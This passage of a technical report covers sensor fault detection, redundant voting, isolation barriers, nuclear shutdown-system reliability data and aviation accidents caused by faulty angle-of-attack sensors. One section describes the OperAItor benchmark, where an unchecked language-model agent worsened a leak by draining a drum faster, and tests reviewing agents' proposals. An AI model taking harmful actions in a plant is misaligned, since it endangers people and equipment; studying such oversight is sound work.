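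In one test, the reactor's pressure sensor suddenly began to read 1.2 bar too low. Because this reading no longer fitted the others, the residual let the monitor confirm a fault within one minute, the shortest time that the three-sample rule allows. A second statistic, which measures how unusual the plant's state is within the normal patterns, responded clearly only about half an hour after the fault began. By then the controller had acted on the false pressure and disturbed the plant.

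Faults were easier to detect than to identify. Across 20 scenarios, a simple rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14, the language model GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. Many of the errors were mix-ups between faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted gas vent and a biased pressure sensor. Mistaking a restricted vent for a biased sensor is dangerous because the system may then discard a correct warning.

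### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold detects small faults quickly but also causes more false alarms on healthy sensors. Suppose the residual of a healthy sensor is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the system checks it once a minute, with each check's random error independent of the others. The table compares four rules for raising an alarm.

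| Residual that raises an alarm | False alarms | Average time to catch a 3-point bias | Average time to catch a 1-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 points, once | 66 a day | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Above 3 points, once | 4 a day | 2 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Above 4 points, once | One in 11 days | 6 minutes | 12 hours |
| Above 2 points, three times in a row | One in 8 days | 4 minutes | 5 hours |

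A threshold of 2 points would cause so many false alarms that staff would soon ignore the alarm. A threshold of 4 points makes false alarms rare but leaves a small bias in place for half a day. Requiring three high residuals in a row gives almost as few false alarms and catches both faults sooner.

This advantage depends on successive errors being independent. If a faulty flow meter shifts the prediction by 3 points for an hour, the next 60 checks all contain the same error, so three of them provide little more evidence than one.

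The system also keeps using the faulty reading while it waits for confirmation. Five minutes of this may be harmless in a large tank where conditions change slowly, but it would be too long for an aircraft's flight controls.

### Excluding a sensor and readmitting it

*A Fault Integrator Based Vote&Monitor Design for Gracefull Degradation* (Arslan, Tugrul and colleagues) describes aircraft control software that first drops any signal whose source has failed its built-in test. It then excludes any signal that stays far from the median for a prolonged time, and averages the rest. A "fault integrator" keeps brief disturbances from triggering an exclusion. Fault integrators are typically counters that rise with each bad sample and fall with each good one, and the software excludes the sensor once the count reaches a limit.

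The exclusion logic can itself contain faults. Arslan and colleagues tested theirs with hand-written test cases, which exercised only 62% of it but exposed three errors. After correcting these, they generated test cases automatically and reached full coverage.

Averaging also lets a faulty sensor distort the output until the sensor is excluded. If three sensors read 50, 51 and 100, their average is 67 until the integrator reaches its limit, while their median is 51 from the start. Mid-value selection, which always passes on the median, therefore limits the damage from one bad sensor before any check has identified it.

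An excluded sensor may later return to normal. Domajnko mentions faults that come from the surroundings and disappear once conditions improve. Permanently excluding sensors with such faults would be wasteful, and a passing disturbance such as a lightning strike could remove every sensor in turn. But if sensors were readmitted automatically, one whose error hovered around the threshold would keep joining and leaving the vote, and each change would alter the number of channels needed for a stop.

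Designers reduce this switching by making the condition for return stricter than the condition for exclusion. The boiler's system might exclude a gauge at a residual of 3 points and readmit it only after the residual has stayed below 1 point for ten minutes. The protective interlocks in OperAItor, which are automatic safety actions, use the same principle. One acts when reactor pressure reaches 4.00 bar and can reset only once the pressure has fallen below 3.80 bar and someone has requested the reset.

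An excluded sensor that agrees with the others again may not have recovered, because the others may have drifted towards it. A cautious design readmits a sensor automatically after one brief disturbance but requires an independent calibration after a long or repeated fault. The Westinghouse patent partly implements this approach, with logic that recovers from momentary deviations but keeps a record of persistent ones.

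### Barriers between circuits

Protection systems often share their readings with displays, computers and controllers that meet lower safety standards, so these connections need isolation barriers. Relays can serve as barriers. In an optical isolator, the protected circuit drives a small light, and a detector on the other side converts the light back into a current. A transformer-based isolator sends the signal across as a changing magnetic field.

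To qualify an isolator, engineers apply the "maximum credible fault", the largest electrical fault that could plausibly reach its output, and check that the protected side keeps working. NRC staff questioned this test in June 1987 because, according to the NRC's *Issue 142 Leakage through Electrical Isolators in Instrumentation Circuits*, some devices performed acceptably at the maximum fault but let significant voltage or current through at lower levels. One possible reason is that a large fault burns out a component and breaks the circuit, while a smaller one leaves it intact. Testing at the maximum alone is enough only if leakage increases with the size of the fault.

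The NRC had little evidence of how much this mattered. Its best estimate was that fixing the isolators would prevent 2.6×10⁻⁵ core melts per year in each pressurised water reactor, but to get this figure it assumed that leaks doubled the probability of failures in the affected circuits and of related operator errors. Other assumptions gave results from 5.4×10⁻⁶ to 4.4×10⁻⁴, an 81-fold range.

Operating experience was more reassuring. The NRC knew of one case in which a power-line disturbance had produced a false signal and shut down a reactor. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the resolution of Generic Issue 142* (1993) found no recorded case of damage to a safety system. The agency closed the issue without new requirements for existing plants, but warned that this experience came partly from plants with mostly electromechanical controls and might not apply to digital ones.

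Laboratory tests supported both the concern and the decision. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Selected Fault Testing of Electronic Isolation Devices* (1994) describes tests in which engineers applied faults to 12 isolator models in steps from 10% to 110% of the maximum. The largest leak did not always occur at the maximum, so the laboratory recommended testing at several levels in future. But no leak exceeded 350 microjoules, which the laboratory considered insignificant.

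In the same tests, 10 of the 12 models stopped transmitting their signal, so the protected side was safe but the equipment on the other side lost its reading. Five of the models carried several channels. In three of these, a fault on one channel stopped all of them because they shared a power supply on the output side. Separate power supplies prevent this failure. Designers also run the cables of redundant channels along separate routes so that one fire or flood can't disable them all.

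An isolation barrier can also be incomplete. In 1984 the owner of the Waterford 3 reactor in Louisiana found that a failed relay in the plant's monitoring computer could change the readings that reached the protection system. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-86* (1984) explains that the buffers between the two systems isolated only one of the two wires in each circuit. The fault could return along the other wire and make the containment pressure appear safe when it was not. The NRC warned that such a defect could disable several channels measuring the same quantity, and even channels measuring different ones. The owner found the defect before the plant began operating and disconnected the cables. Software often lacks even a partial barrier, since a monitor may share processors and networks with the service it watches.

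### What US rules require

The NRC's *Appendix A to Part 50* sets general design criteria for power reactors, and four of them govern the independence of protection systems:

- Criterion 21 requires that no single failure removes the protective function and that staff can test the system while the reactor runs.
- Criterion 22 requires that events such as earthquakes, accidents and maintenance do not defeat the redundant channels together. Designers must use diversity as far as is practical.
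- Criterion 23 requires the system to go to a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or becomes disconnected.
- Criterion 24 requires separation between protection and control. If any single part of the control system fails, or any part that the two systems share, what remains must still meet every requirement for a protection system.

Criterion 24 therefore permits shared sensors, but the designer must show that protection would still be complete without them. The rule is less strict where the hazard is smaller. NRC guidance for research reactors says that most can be acceptably safe without this separation.

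### How one gauge can cause an accident and weaken the protection

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. If this second supply runs too low, the reactor loses its normal way of shedding heat. The Westinghouse design in the patent has three level gauges on each steam generator, and the reactor shuts down automatically when any two of them show a very low level.

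In the original design, one of the three gauges also supplied the controller that regulates water flow into the steam generator. *Advanced Digital Feedwater Control System Median Signal Selector* (Erin, 1989), a Westinghouse report for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, gives two reasons for such sharing. Control and protection cannot disagree about the level if they use the same measurement, which reduces spurious trips, and staff have fewer instruments to calibrate.

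The danger arises if the shared gauge fails high:

1. The true level is 50%, but the shared gauge reads 100%.
2. The controller responds to the apparent excess by cutting the flow of water. Steam keeps leaving, so the true level falls.
3. The reactor now needs a low-level trip, but the shared gauge still reads 100% and doesn't call for one. Both of the other gauges must do so.
4. If one of those two has a hidden fault, only one call reaches the voter. The low-level trip fails.

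A single fault has made a trip necessary and removed one of the three votes. With the failure rates from the earlier example and no shared causes of failure, the two remaining gauges would fail to trip the reactor 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.008% for all three.

The original design had an electrical isolator between the gauge and the controller, but an isolator doesn't help when the signal is wrong but electrically normal, as it was here. Erin distinguishes physical interaction, in which an electrical fault spreads from the control system to the protection system, from functional interaction, in which the control system's actions affect the ability to protect the core.

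In such cases, the NRC applied the industry standard IEEE 279, which requires protection to survive one random failure in addition to the gauge failure that started the accident. Two-out-of-three voting does not meet this requirement on its own.

Westinghouse originally met this requirement with an additional trip, which stopped the reactor if either unshared gauge showed a low level and much less water was entering than steam was leaving. The trip needed two steam-flow channels and two water-flow channels, and Erin and colleagues state that it had no other purpose. Some plants installed a fourth level gauge instead, according to an earlier version of the report for the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, *Advanced Digital Feedwater Control System Median Signal Selector* (Erin and Adams, 1988).

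The median signal selector prevents a single faulty gauge from pushing the controller's input outside the range of the two healthy gauges' readings. All three gauges send their readings to the selector through separate isolators. It takes the higher reading of each pair and passes on the lowest of the three results. With healthy readings of 50 and 51 and a faulty reading of 100, the pairs give 51, 100 and 100, so the controller receives 51. If the faulty gauge read 0, the controller would receive 50.

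The controller therefore keeps the water flowing, and the reactor does not need to trip. Since the failed gauge no longer starts an accident, the designer does not have to assume a second failure as well. The two working gauges can still trip the reactor if some other event lowers the level. This allowed Westinghouse to remove the additional trip and its four flow channels from the protection system.

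The selector also checks that each gauge's reading is within range and compares all three pairs of readings. One bad gauge triggers an alarm, but automatic control continues. If a second gauge fails, the selector switches the water controller to manual and holds the last median from before the failure.

The selector is a single microprocessor and can fail too. But it belongs to the control system, so if it sends the controller a false level, all three gauges are still available to trip the reactor. This is better than the original design, where the false level came from one of the gauges that vote on whether to trip. The selector is useful only if it picks the median correctly, so the Diablo Canyon design let staff test it while the plant was running.

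Two gauges with the same fault can defeat the arrangement. Suppose both stick at 70%, which is within the normal range. The median is then 70%, so the controller reduces the flow. As the true level falls, the healthy gauge's reading moves away from the other two, and the pairwise comparison flags it as faulty. Because only one gauge appears to have failed, the selector leaves the controller on automatic. When the level becomes dangerously low, the voter does not trigger a stop because it receives only one of the two stop signals it requires.

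### Sharing three sensors in a process plant

Chemical plants have adopted the same combination, often without analysing it. Dowell describes facilities that use the median of three sensors for control and the same three sensors for a two-out-of-three (2oo3) trip. The trip is meant to protect against control system failures, among other things. But under the standard method of risk assessment, a protective layer counts only if it is independent of the event it protects against, and these trips are not independent of a sensor failure.

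Dowell modelled the three sensors as moving between working, degraded and failed states as faults occur and technicians repair them. In the model, each sensor failed at a rate of 0.0167 per year, or about once in 60 years. The plant detected 90% of failures at once and repaired them in an average of 72 hours, and an annual proof test found the rest. The three sensors together had a 5.6×10⁻⁴ probability of failing on demand. Dowell judged this reasonable for the sensor part of trips at the two lowest of the four standard safety levels, where the whole trip must work at least 90% or 99% of the times it is needed.

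Almost all of that probability appears to come from calibration errors that make two or three sensors wrong together. For the undetected drifts in the model, the 2oo3 voting formula for independent failures gives only about 3×10⁻⁶, and the shared calibration errors are the only likely source of the difference.

The figure is a fair estimate for dangers that begin outside the sensors, such as a stuck valve, but not for dangers the sensors themselves cause. Dowell estimates that the group fails as a control instrument at a rate of 1.12×10⁻³ per year, or about once in 900 years. If the trip had its own sensors, an analyst could multiply this rate by 5.6×10⁻⁴ and expect an unprotected failure about once in 1.6 million years. With shared sensors, the same fault that makes the controller misbehave, two sensors wrong in the same direction, also disables the trip, so the correct figure is close to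 once in 900 years.

Dowell accepts the shared arrangement only if technicians repair detected failures within 72 hours, the trip system powers the sensors, and the control system still calculates a sensible middle value when one sensor is missing. A trip must also switch the controller to manual and close its valve. Otherwise the controller may respond to the sudden drop in flow by trying to reopen the valve.

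### Separate measurements in a plant run by AI agents

OperAItor separates control from protection more thoroughly than either of these designs does. Its simulated plant makes acetone, and language-model agents respond to faults by changing targets, starting spare pumps or reducing production. Below them, eight conventional controllers regulate the plant. Eleven interlocks protect it, and the agents cannot override them or change their limits.

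The biased pressure sensor shows why the controller and the interlock need separate measurements. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. When the sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, the controller closes the gas vent to bring the reading back to 3.0 bar, which pushes the true pressure towards 4.2 bar. The interlock stops the heating and opens the vents when the true pressure reaches 4.00 bar. If it used the controller's sensor, the reading at that point would be only 2.8 bar, and the interlock would not act until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar.

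This kind of protection also limits the harm from an agent's mistakes. In one scenario, a liquid storage drum began to leak, and an agent whose actions nobody checked lowered the target level, which drained the drum faster. The interlock stopped the plant after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes before the plant stopped when no agent intervened.

Vyas and Mercangöz also tested ways to check an agent's proposals before they took effect. In one arrangement, a second call to the same language model reviewed each proposal. In another, fixed rules required every proposal to cite measurements from a trusted record and treated the model's diagnosis as unproven. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, compared with 18 without agents.

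| Agent model and procedure | No check | Same model as reviewer | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after alarms | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions after alarms | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions after alarms | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions after alarms | 13 | 15 | 7 |

Review by the same model usually made little difference or did harm. Vyas and Mercangöz note that a proposer and reviewer from the same model family may share errors. The fixed rules helped the weakest model most, although part of the benefit may have come from the structured form agents had to fill in. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance.

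The interlocks read the simulator's true physical state without noise, bias or delay, which is impossible in a real plant. A real interlock needs its own pressure sensor, which can drift or share a calibration error with the controller's sensor. The benchmark therefore shows what separation achieves when the protective measurement is perfect. Even perfect measurements do not guarantee a safe result, because when the benchmark's vent is faulty, it opens only 20% of the way even if the interlock orders it fully open.

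## Operating records of reactor shutdown systems

Stopping a reactor requires working logic, breakers and control rods as well as a correct sensor reading. Like sensors, these parts can fail together for a shared reason. US plants have reported such failures for decades, and researchers working for the NRC have used the reports to calculate how often a whole shutdown system would fail.

### Two trains and two breakers

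Like the Babcock & Wilcox system, the shutdown system of a typical four-loop Westinghouse reactor has four sensor channels and 2oo4 voting. The channels feed two logic trains, separate sets of electronics that each count all four votes. Each train sends its trip signal through a single circuit card, the undervoltage driver card, to its own circuit breaker. Opening either breaker drops the rods, so the trains and breakers form a 1oo2 system.

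Each breaker has two devices that can open it. The undervoltage coil carries current during normal operation and keeps the breaker closed, so the breaker should open when the current stops. The shunt trip coil normally carries no current and opens the breaker when it receives some.

### The Salem failures of 1983

In the 1960s, US regulators did not require nuclear plants to be designed to cope with a failed emergency shutdown. The shutdown systems had so much redundancy that regulators put the chance of a reactor needing an emergency shutdown and failing to shut down at less than one in a million per year. In 1969 an advisory committee on reactor safety warned that failures shared by the redundant parts could make the true chance higher.

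In February 1983 the trip system failed twice at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey while the reactor was at low power. The automatic signal reached the breakers, but the undervoltage coils did not open them. At that time the automatic signal went only to these coils. The shunt trip coils responded only to the manual switches in the control room, which operators used to stop the reactor.

The breakers were redundant, but both depended on the same kind of undervoltage device and the same maintenance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary* lists dirt, wear and lack of lubrication among the breaker problems of the early 1980s. More sensors would not have helped, because the fault was downstream of the point where the sensors' votes are combined.

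The NRC called for better testing and maintenance, and for the automatic signal to go to the shunt trip coil as well. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), an analysis of Westinghouse plants, concludes that the coil change would have prevented the Salem failures. It gave each existing breaker a second automatic way to open that does not share the first coil's weaknesses. Both coils still act on the same mechanism, so neither can open a jammed breaker.

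The NRC also wanted equipment that would work if the main trip system failed completely. Between 1984 and 1986 it set out the requirements now in 10 CFR 50.62. In Westinghouse plants, the added equipment limits the consequences of a failed trip. Babcock & Wilcox plants have a diverse second trip system that drops the control rods itself.

### From 15,000 records to one probability

Eide and colleagues began their study with 1984 to see how the systems had performed since Salem. From then through 1995, Westinghouse plants had 1,845 unplanned trips, and the protection system worked every time.

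Equipment with no recorded failures can still fail, so the researchers used a standard statistical method that counts such a record as half a failure. They estimated the probability of failure at 2.7×10⁻⁴ per demand, with a 90% range from 1.1×10⁻⁶ to 1.0×10⁻³. Adding 3,262 tests of the logic trains lowered the estimate to 9.8×10⁻⁵. The researchers considered both estimates too high because they reflected the small number of demands more than the quality of the equipment.

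They therefore studied component failures. Engineers with experience running plants reviewed about 15,000 records from the reports that plants must send to the NRC and from an industry database of equipment failures. For each record, they judged whether the fault affected the component's safety function and whether the failure was complete. They did not count a breaker that opened without a signal, because opening it stops the reactor, or a breaker that was out of adjustment but still opened.

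Between 800 and 900 failures remained, and about half were definite. For the others, the records were too vague to settle one or both questions, so the researchers counted only a fraction of these failures. They also identified cases where several components had failed for the same reason, and used trips and test schedules to estimate how often each type of component had needed to work. For the driver cards, for example, they counted two failures in 7,424 demands.

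These figures went into a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of component failures could cause a system to fail. In this tree, the system fails if both trains fail, both breakers stay closed, three of the four channels fail, or at least ten of about 50 rods do not drop. The tree has separate entries for independent and shared failures.

The resulting probability of failure on demand was 2.2×10⁻⁵, or one failure in about 45,000 demands, with a 90% range from 5.8×10⁻⁶ to 5.7×10⁻⁵. Shared failures accounted for about 95% of this probability. Independent failures alone would have given about 10⁻⁶, so ignoring shared causes would have made the system appear about 20 times as reliable.

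### Results for the four reactor makers

Similar studies covered the other three US reactor makers. The table gives the mean probability of failure on demand, first for the automatic system alone and then with credit for an operator who presses the manual trip button.

| Maker | Records reviewed | Automatic trip only | With operator | Due to shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 15,000 | 2.2×10⁻⁵ | 5.5×10⁻⁶ | 95% |
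| General Electric | 7,000 | 5.8×10⁻⁶ | 2.6×10⁻⁶ | over 99.9% |
| Combustion Engineering, four design groups | 2,400 | 6.5×10⁻⁶ to 7.5×10⁻⁶ | 1.6×10⁻⁶ to 5.7×10⁻⁶ | 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Oconee design | 600 (both designs) | 7.8×10⁻⁷ | 8.7×10⁻⁹ | over 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse design | | 1.6×10⁻⁶ | 8.4×10⁻⁷ | over 99% |

Shared failure of the two driver cards, not sensor failure, was the main weakness of the Westinghouse system, accounting for 46% of the total. The comparators contributed 11.5%, the voting cards 9.7%, and the trip breakers 7.4%, although most earlier studies had predicted that the breakers would contribute the most.

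Part of the reason is that the sensor channels have a kind of diversity that the driver cards lack. Almost any dangerous condition in a reactor disturbs at least three measured quantities, each with its own set of sensors, but every trip signal in a train has to pass through the same driver card. To keep the fault tree manageable, the researchers modelled only two of these quantities, and the channels contributed about 20% of the total. With three, their share fell to about 10%.

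In General Electric's boiling water reactors, water pressure pushes the rods in from below. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1999), in *Reliability Study*, the General Electric volume of the series, attribute 58% of the failure probability to the channels and 32% to the hydraulic units that move the rods. Most of the hydraulic part came from shared failures of solenoid valves. In 1984, an unsuitable seating material affected all the pilot valves that start the rods' insertion. According to the researchers, plants found such slowly developing problems in time because they were required to test 10% of their rods every four months.

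A serious failure also occurred at a boiling water reactor, Browns Ferry Unit 3, in 1980, when 76 of 185 rods did not insert fully. The vessel that receives water displaced by the moving rods had not drained, so the rods had nowhere to push the water, however many channels signaled a trip. By the period of the study, this kind of failure contributed less than 1% of the total.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* found that the largest contributions came from shared failures of the trip relays and, in designs that have breakers, of the breakers' mechanical parts.

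The two Babcock & Wilcox designs show why a diverse second trip has to drop different rods from the main trip. At Oconee, the main trip drops one group of rods and the second trip drops another. At Davis-Besse, both trips drop all the rods, so a fault shared by the rods defeats both. Rod failures contributed significantly to the Davis-Besse figure and nothing to Oconee's.

### The operator as another channel

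The benefit of a manual trip depends on where the operator's signal enters the system. The breakdown for Westinghouse plants makes this visible:

| Part of the system | Contribution without operator | Contribution with operator |
|---|---|---|
| Logic trains | 1.3×10⁻⁵ | 1.3×10⁻⁷ |
| Sensor channels | 5.1×10⁻⁶ | 2.6×10⁻⁶ |
| Breakers | 1.6×10⁻⁶ | 1.6×10⁻⁶ |
| Rods | 1.2×10⁻⁶ | 1.2×10⁻⁶ |

The manual signal bypasses the driver cards, so it removes nearly all of the risk from the trains. It does not help with a jammed breaker or a stuck rod. It removes some of the risk from the channels, but not all, because operators learn of the danger partly from the same instruments. Eide and colleagues assumed that operators would fail to act 1% of the time if the control room showed the trip signals, but 50% of the time if most of those signals were missing.

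In Combustion Engineering plants, including manual shutdown by the operator in the analysis improved the result by 78% in one design group but by only 13% in another. The second group uses contactors instead of breakers, and their shared failure dominates its risk. The manual signal probably depends on the same contactors.

Oconee's 99% improvement needs more caution. The figure, 8.7×10⁻⁹, is one failure in 115 million demands, which is too small for any trip record to confirm. It is close to the automatic system's failure probability multiplied by an assumed 1% chance of operator error. It does not account for a cause that both disables the equipment and distracts or misleads the operators.

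### How much rests on judgement

A failure probability of 2.2×10⁻⁵ per trip is too low to have been observed directly. At the average rate of unplanned trips between 1984 and 1995, Westinghouse plants would have needed about 300 years to reach one expected failure. The trip record also can't rule out a much higher probability. If the true value were ten times higher, the plants would still have had a 67% chance of getting through 1,845 trips without a failure.

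The largest single contribution comes from the driver cards, although the researchers counted no shared failures of these cards in their main calculation. Maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant in 1989, but the researchers excluded this event because the plant was shut down and staff found the damage before restarting. They instead used the general pattern of shared failures in Westinghouse protection systems, which implies that about 3% of driver card failures disable both cards.

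There was a reasonable argument for leaving the event out, but another case weakens it. In June 1991 staff at a plant failed to notice that maintenance had damaged a driver card. The reactor returned to power with one train disabled, and the damage was found only in a review after an unplanned trip. The other train worked during that trip, but if the same maintenance had damaged both cards, the automatic trip would have failed. Some plants later installed cards with a fuse that makes such damage less likely and began testing the cards after certain kinds of maintenance. The researchers found no further driver card failures up to 1995.

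The breaker figures also depend on which failures are counted. Data up to 1982 had suggested that a breaker fails to open in 4×10⁻³ of demands. Eide and colleagues calculated 2.9×10⁻⁴ for the undervoltage coil and mechanism together, and 1.6×10⁻⁶ for shared failure of both breakers. These figures are based on zero mechanical failures in 13,546 demands. They exclude the five mechanical failures in the records, which all occurred in tests on plants that were shut down, where the failure rate differed from the rate at power.

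The definition of failure is partly a choice. The researchers counted the system as failed if ten or more rods did not drop. Earlier studies had set the threshold at two or three, and one analysis found that a reactor would still shut down in most situations with 25 rods stuck.

Such choices explain much of the disagreement between published estimates. In the 1970s, three estimates from whole-system records ranged from 3.0×10⁻⁶ to 1.1×10⁻⁴. The lowest included 75,000 trips of naval reactors, and the highest included a failure at the German Kahl reactor. Later estimates for individual Westinghouse plants ranged from 1.2×10⁻⁶ to 1.8×10⁻⁴. Eide and colleagues attribute this 150-fold spread to modelling assumptions and generic data rather than to real differences between the plants.

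The records are a more reliable guide to what goes wrong and how staff find it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, normal wear or settings that had drifted out of specification caused 80% of shared failures in shutdown systems across all four makers. Design and manufacturing errors caused 7%, and human errors 6%. Most of these events were partial degradations, and staff usually found them through tests or routine tours. Only two of the failures in the Combustion Engineering study were discovered during a real trip, and neither was a shared failure.

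In Westinghouse plants, independent component failures fell from 81 in 1985 to 38 in 1995, and shared failures fell from 23 in 1986 to 5 in 1994.

### Newer data on shared failures

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the NRC's database of common-cause failures, which also covers pumps, valves, generators and other safety equipment. The laboratory's most recent full set of estimates, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), uses data from 2006 to 2020.

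This database includes an event if at least two components of one system fail or degrade within a short period from a single cause that the others in the group are also exposed to. Analysts then weight the event by how badly each component had degraded, how close together in time the failures were, and how likely they were to share a cause. Three pumps that are all degraded but still running might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure.

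The general estimates have fallen by half. In data from 1991 to 2005, a failure in a pair of components took out both about 4% of the time. In data from 1997 to 2015, the figure was 2%. For a pair, this number plays the role of the beta factor. The number of events has fallen faster still:

| Period | Shared failures per year | Complete failures of the whole group per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
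| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

A single average also hides large differences between types of equipment. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the starting estimates for water strainers are two to three times higher than the general ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40–70% lower. Debris in the cooling water can block every strainer at once. The laboratory and the NRC now prefer separate estimates for each type of component, and planned a 2026 update using data from 2011 to 2025.

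Ma and colleagues warn that the decline in events will make future estimates harder. With few failures to count, the result depends mostly on the starting estimate, which comes from other equipment. For example, Ma and Kvarfordt corrected a first edition that had included plants with only one turbine-driven emergency feedwater pump, which have no second such pump that could fail with it. Removing those plants left five, none of which had recorded a failure to start, either single or shared. The estimated chance that one pump's failure to start would extend to a second rose from 0.6% to 2%.

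## Accident investigations in which sensors misled the system

Reactor records show how often parts fail, but rarely how a false reading leads to a harmful action. Accident investigators reconstruct that sequence in detail from flight recorders, simulations and tests of the failed parts. Five of the six main cases below come from aviation and one from a nuclear plant. In four of the six, the aircraft or plant had at least three sensors for the quantity that was measured wrongly.

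Three of the aircraft cases involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Small vanes on the fuselage turn with the airflow and measure the angle. Flight computers use the readings to push the nose down before a stall develops.

### One sensor in control of the trim

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. But MCAS, the software that automatically trimmed the nose down at high angles of attack, used only one at a time.

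Indonesia's accident investigators found that the faulty sensor in use read about 21° too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it. According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), this sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, and Boeing had not disclosed the system to pilots. The aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight, just after technicians installed the sensor. The crew of that flight left their defect report incomplete, and nobody fixed the problem.

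Boeing's safety assessment classed a false activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification depended on how quickly pilots would react. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming a response within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing also had not examined repeated false activations. In effect, the design relied on the pilots as its second channel, although they had only seconds to diagnose a fault in a system they had never heard of.

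A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after MCAS again acted on a false reading from one sensor. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. The corrected software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, compares readings from both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. The software doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

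### Two frozen sensors against a working one

The Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, which should allow the computers to identify a faulty one. On 27 November 2008 an A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The airline was about to return the aircraft to its owner, and the crew was carrying out checks that the lease required.

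Workers had earlier rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the French investigation, reports that water entered at least two of the three sensors and later froze. Sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving while the aircraft was cruising at 32,000 feet and remained stuck for the rest of the flight, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

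The crew later slowed the aircraft at a relatively low altitude, expecting the computers to prevent a stall. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by French accident investigators, describes the pilots as demonstrating this protection rather than checking it. The true angle of attack rose as the aircraft slowed, but the frozen sensors still showed the small angle of normal cruise. The protection did not activate, the aircraft stalled, and the crew lost control.

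The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) describes this aircraft family's voting logic in its *Interim Report* (2015) on a later incident. The computers compare each sensor's reading with the mean of all three and reject any sensor that deviates by more than a set amount. Unless they have rejected sensor 1 or sensor 2, they use only those two to control the aircraft.

Suppose sensors 1 and 2 have frozen at 4° and sensor 3 correctly reads 10°. The mean is 6°, so each frozen sensor deviates from it by 2° and the working sensor by 4°. Whatever the gap, the working sensor deviates twice as far as the frozen ones, so it reaches the limit first. Even before then, its reading has no effect on the controls.

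In the incident that the BFU investigated, the same fault had the opposite result. On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing over northern Spain when sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5°. The protection acts at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies faster. By the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, that angle had fallen to 4.2°, so the computers treated the frozen reading as a danger and lowered the nose. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the captain stopped the descent by pulling the control stick all the way back. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that worked.

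The frozen sensors prevented a necessary protective action near Perpignan and triggered an unnecessary one over Spain. Which failure occurs depends on what the aircraft does after the sensors freeze.

The people diagnosing the problem over Spain also started with the wrong sensor. A maintenance message listed sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off that sensor's data unit. The crew switched it off, but nothing changed. The technicians then studied the readings and suspected that the other two sensors had frozen. When the crew switched off data unit 2, almost an hour after the descent began, the protection shut down and the aircraft flew normally again.

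A stuck-value check might have caught this fault, because the readings did not change for about an hour and a half. To prevent the descent, though, it would have had to act within about seven minutes of the readings freezing. Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead introduced an emergency procedure in December 2014 in which pilots switch off two of the three data units to deliberately remove the protection. Airbus described this as a temporary measure while it worked on a permanent solution. The manufacturer examined the sensors and found no contamination or damage that could explain the blockage, so its cause remained unclear.

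### A filter with a gap

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to one faulty data unit combined with a gap in the software that filtered its readings.

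The A330 has three data units, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. For most quantities, the flight computers used the median of the three units' values. For the angle of attack, Airbus had them use the average of sensors 1 and 2 instead, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too.

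An average is vulnerable to a single bad reading, so Airbus added three safeguards:

- If any sensor differed from the median by more than a threshold for over one second, the computers rejected its data unit for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 exceeded its threshold even briefly, the computers ignored both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
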